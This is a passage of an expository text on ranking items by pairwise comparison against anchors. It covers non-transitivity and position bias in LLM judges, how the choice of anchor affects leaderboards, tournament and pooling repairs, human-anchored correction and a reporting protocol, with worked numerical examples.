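The hotel results are the hardest to interpret. The test assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price, so it does not allow for a fixed budget. The hotels cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, and a traveller with a limit of $500 could break the formula and still be consistent. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each kind of question and did not test people, whose stated prices depend on the wording too. So the results don't show whether the models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they estimate.

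## How the choice of anchors changes a ranking, and how to repair it

The way to rank many items with the fewest comparisons is to compare each of them with a single anchor and sort them by win rate. This assumes transitivity. If the painting beats the dog and the dog beats the houseplant, a tester who uses the dog as the anchor ranks the painting above the houseplant without comparing the two.

The cycle in the worked example shows what happens when the assumption fails. The painting beats the dog, the dog beats the houseplant, and the houseplant beats the painting.

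| Anchor | Win rates against the anchor | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Painting 65%, houseplant 5% | Painting, dog, houseplant |
| Houseplant | Dog 95%, painting 45% | Dog, houseplant, painting |
| Painting | Houseplant 55%, dog 35% | Houseplant, painting, dog |

Each item ranks first with one anchor and last with another. Each ranking matches the results for the two pairs the tester asked about and contradicts the result for the third. With the painting as the anchor, the houseplant ranks above the dog, although the dog wins 95% of their direct comparisons.

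The order can change with the anchor even without a cycle. Suppose the painting beats the dog 55% of the time and the houseplant 80% of the time, while the dog beats the houseplant 90% of the time. The direct comparisons put the painting first, the dog second and the houseplant third, but using the houseplant as the anchor puts the dog first. All anchors give the same order only if the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

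### Evidence from model leaderboards

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gave the first detailed evidence that this affects leaderboards. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4-Turbo as the fixed opponent, or baseline. Their main judge was also GPT-4-Turbo. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and used its answer probabilities as win rates.

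They measured violations in two ways. One is the share of instructions on which the judge's choices among three models break transitivity, counting win rates between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. The other, soft non-transitivity deviation, also takes account of how large the violation is:

1. Convert the win rates of two of the three pairs into Bradley–Terry score gaps.
2. Combine the gaps to predict the win rate of the remaining pair.
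3. Measure the distance between the predicted and observed win rates, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if they are equal.
4. Repeat this for each of the three pairs and average the results.

In the painting example, the win rates for the other two pairs imply that the dog beats the houseplant 31% of the time, far from the observed 95%. Deviations between real models were much smaller. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

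With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, violations were more common among models of similar quality. Its preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions for three models far apart in quality and on 8.4% for three close ones. For the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was 21% to 23% regardless of the gaps in quality. Most of these violations involved ties. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie threshold, the shares fell to between 0.2% and 2.9% for both judges.

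Position bias plays a large part in non-transitivity. On 217 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo kept all three of its preferences among the three close models when the response order was reversed, and only one of these instructions gave non-transitive preferences. Of the other 588 instructions, 67 did. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and suggest that the judge's criteria are non-transitive for similar responses, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for that. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* makes a stronger case for causes beyond noise around one ranking.

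Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline by using each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% kept their position between any two rankings. These figures may overstate the disagreement, because four swaps between neighbours would move eight of the 20 models but change the order of only 4 of the 190 pairs. The average win rates contained no cycles, but one appeared when the researchers used a single call in a random order for each comparison instead of two calls in each order.

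Later studies confirm that true cycles are rare. *Pair Difficulty Matters* counted a pair as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order in which the two items were shown. It found 0.0% cyclic triads for all 12 combinations of judge and text set. But in 4% to 29% of triads, A tied with B and B tied with C, while A and C did not tie, as often happens with close items.

An average can also hide a few very inconsistent cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were cyclic, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. That share is high partly because eight summaries form 56 triads. If each triad had an independent 1% chance of being cyclic, 43% of documents would contain a cycle. This doesn't easily explain the worst document, though.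 With Mistral Small as the judge, 17 of its 56 triads were cyclic, more than the 14 expected if a coin toss decided each comparison.

### Why top and bottom anchors say little about the middle

Changing the anchor can change the ranking even if the judge is perfectly transitive, because some anchors provide more information than others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Five judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then checked how well the ranking from each anchor matched the ranking from all pairs.

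Models in the middle of the ranking made the most useful anchors, and usefulness fell toward both the top and the bottom. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on the mid-level Gemma 3 27B ordered 5 of 231 pairs differently from the full ranking (a Kendall's τ of 0.957), while the ranking based on o3, the strongest model, ordered 21 differently (0.818).

A simple calculation explains the shape. If a share p of the models beats the anchor on a given prompt, two randomly chosen models get different results with a probability of about

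2p(1 − p)

The share of model pairs in which one model beats the anchor and the other loses to it is 50% when half the models beat the anchor, but only about 10% when one in twenty does. The anchor o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts don't help rank the other models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models receive different verdicts against the anchor. The share of informative comparisons ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini. This share can exceed 50% because the judges also distinguished clear wins from slight ones.

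Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts. According to the power analysis, an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold requires 617 informative prompts. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,370 with o3, more than the benchmark has. If the model does better on 60% of the informative prompts, totals of 251 and 341 are enough. When an average of 54% of prompts are informative, a test that also uses the margins of victory reduces the total needed in the 55% case from 1,143 to 930.

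The same applies to a scale that runs from a rock to a dog. Suppose the painting scores 1, the houseplant 0 and the rock −2. The painting beats the rock 95% of the time and the houseplant beats it 88% of the time. If a tester uses only the rock as the anchor, the expected difference reaches the 5% threshold after about 79 trials per item, or about 1,400 if the rock scores −5. With an anchor halfway between the painting and the houseplant, the win rates would be 62% and 38%, and 21 trials per item would be enough.

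Extreme anchors are still useful for marking the ends of the scale, and a tester can only discover that an item ranks unexpectedly below a baseline if the comparison includes that baseline. To order the items in between, the tester needs anchors close to them. Which anchors are central depends on the items, so a tester comparing only strong models needs a stronger anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that ten prompts and a few models were enough to identify the least informative anchors in advance.

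A ranking can match the full ranking closely and still differ from people's preferences. DeepSeek-V3's full ranking had a τ of only 0.495 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models' responses. Rankings from single anchors had τ values from 0.324 for o3 to 0.581 for Qwen3 32B, so some happened to agree with people better than the full ranking did.

### What each repair can and cannot fix

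| Repair | What it can fix | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Several anchors across the scale | Dependence on one anchor, lack of information about the middle | Cycles, offsets that affect a whole type of item |
| All pairs or a tournament | Dependence on a fixed anchor | Dependence on which items take part |
| Pooling several rankers | Errors specific to one ranker | Errors that the rankers share |
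| Correction against human comparisons | Biases linked to measured features | Biases linked to anything unmeasured, cycles |

When Don-Yehiya and colleagues added anchors one at a time in random order, agreement with the full ranking rose and varied less. But a single random anchor gave an average τ of 0.92, compared with 0.82 when the strongest model was the anchor, so replacing a bad anchor can help more than adding anchors to an average one. Using several anchors also reveals crossings.

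**All pairs and tournaments.** Xu and colleagues propose comparing every pair of models in a round-robin tournament and ranking the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Compared with AlpacaEval's single baseline, this raised Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena from 0.632 to 0.684, or from 0.821 to 0.863 when both methods were corrected for the judge's preference for long responses. In each case, the tournament ordered four or five more of the 190 pairs as Chatbot Arena does. Correcting for length fixed about 18 pairs in the single-baseline ranking, so the preference for long responses caused more errors than the use of a single baseline.

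The result of a round robin also depends on which items take part. In the painting example, with 20 trials per pair, the dog wins 26 comparisons, the painting 22 and the houseplant 12, so the dog ranks first. If the tester removes the houseplant, the painting ranks first because it beats the dog 13 to 7.

To reduce the number of matches, Xu and colleagues designed a tournament modelled on the Swiss system in chess, where players meet opponents with similar results. A new model first faces a random opponent. After each match, the tester refits the scores and pairs the new model with the opponent closest in score that it has not yet met. Joining a leaderboard of 19 models takes five matches instead of 19, and the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round robin's did. However, because the new model mostly meets opponents with similar scores, the tester has few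 chances to notice a contradiction involving models with very different scores.

Chance results in the early rounds can also lead to uninformative pairings. For this reason, *DR-Arena* (2026), which ranks six AI research agents, uses four Swiss rounds instead of the minimum of three. *ArenaRL* (2026) trains an agent using tournaments among eight attempts at a task. Agents trained with a round robin won 32.9% of later comparisons, those trained with a knockout tournament seeded by comparisons with an anchor won 32.5%, and those trained with the Swiss format won fewer. These figures measure the trained agents' performance, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the rankings.

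**Pooling rankers.** *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2024), an early example, tested models on sorting 100 search results by relevance with bubble sort and heapsort. Both algorithms compare only some of the pairs and assume transitivity, so when a model's choices are inconsistent, the final order depends on the starting order. For GPT-4, an unfavourable starting order cut the quality of the top ten results from 72 to 40 on a 100-point scale with bubble sort, but only from 73.5 to 72.7 with heapsort.

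Zeng and colleagues combined the two sorted lists with a Borda count, which gives each item points for its position in each list and adds them up. For all nine models, the combined ranking was more stable than bubble sort's but less stable than heapsort's. It needed the comparisons from both sorts, about 4,550 on average, while heapsort alone needed 970 and comparing every pair would take 4,950. Combining the lists is a reasonable choice mainly when the tester doesn't know which sorting method is better.

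Pooling different models helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, a standard formula is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 classification questions, whereas we would expect fewer than one such case if their errors were independent. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability instead of counting all judges equally, but no weighting can correct an error that every judge makes.

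**Correction against human comparisons.** The only one of these repairs that brings in an outside standard is ANCHOR, a method from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*. The anchors are existing models whose scores come from human votes. A new model has no human votes and meets the anchors only in front of language-model judges. The method assumes that a judge's log-odds of preferring response i to response j are

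c(θ_i − θ_j) + ψ(x_i) − ψ(x_j)

Here θ is a model's human score, c is the judge's sensitivity to differences in that score, and ψ is the judge's bias for or against features x of a response, such as its length. Zhou and colleagues first estimate θ from human votes, then c and ψ from the judge's past comparisons, and then the new model's score. A last step corrects for errors in the earlier estimates.

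Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a bias of 0.4 towards the new model's longer responses. The new model beats an anchor 65% of the time, which is 0.62 in log-odds. Subtracting the bias leaves 0.22, and dividing by 0.5 puts the new model 0.44 points above the anchor on the human scale.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, treating each in turn as new. It placed the models an average of 0.55 positions from their human rank, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, partly because the human scores are themselves uncertain.

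This correction can remove an offset against a type of item, which adding anchors or matches cannot do, but only if the measured features identify that type. It also needs enough human data, because only human votes can set the size of the scale. Doubling every human score and halving every judge's sensitivity would leave the judges' predicted choices unchanged. The formula gives each response a single total, cθ + ψ(x), for each judge, so it cannot reproduce a cycle among fixed responses.

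### A consistent ranking from inconsistent choices

All these methods produce a ranking without cycles, but they don't make the judge's choices more consistent. After a round robin, the dog ranks above the painting, yet the model still picks the painting in 65% of direct comparisons. Someone who uses the model to choose between the two will usually get the painting, despite its lower rank.

Reversing choices until no cycles remain has the same limitation, and may not improve accuracy. Gupta and Kumar compared this repair with simple win rates, using human rankings of the eight summarisation systems as the standard. The repair got one more pair right for one judge, one fewer for another, and made no difference for the other two. Mistral Small's ranking had a τ of only 0.07 with the human ranking under every method. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which also uses cycles to filter out unreliable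 judgements, acknowledges that its guarantees require most cycles to be random errors. If a model instead compares different pairs in different ways, the repair discards accurate information about its choices.

### Reporting an anchored ranking

A short protocol lets readers see how much a ranking depends on its anchors:

1. Choose the anchors and their order before collecting any data, and include some near the middle of the scale. Report the share of informative comparisons for each one.
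2. Show every pair in both orders equally often, and report how often the choice changes.
3. Allow ties, and report tie violations separately from cycles. When Xu and colleagues let a reasoning judge declare ties, the number of non-transitive instructions rose from 47 to 92 of 805, counting only exact ties.
4. Repeat each comparison, and state the number of trials, the temperature and the wordings.
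5. Count inverted anchors, weak crossings, strong crossings and unexpected placements separately. Give the number of tests for each, and list the affected items.
6. Refit the ranking without each anchor in turn.

The last step can reveal a problem that isn't visible in a single score. Suppose the rock, the houseplant and the dog have fixed scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the painting beats them in 18, 9 and 13 of 20 comparisons each. The painting's fitted score is 1.11, between the houseplant and the dog. Removing only the rock changes it slightly, to 1.25. Removing only the dog lowers it to −0.09, just below the houseplant, and removing only the houseplant raises it to 2.26, above the dog.
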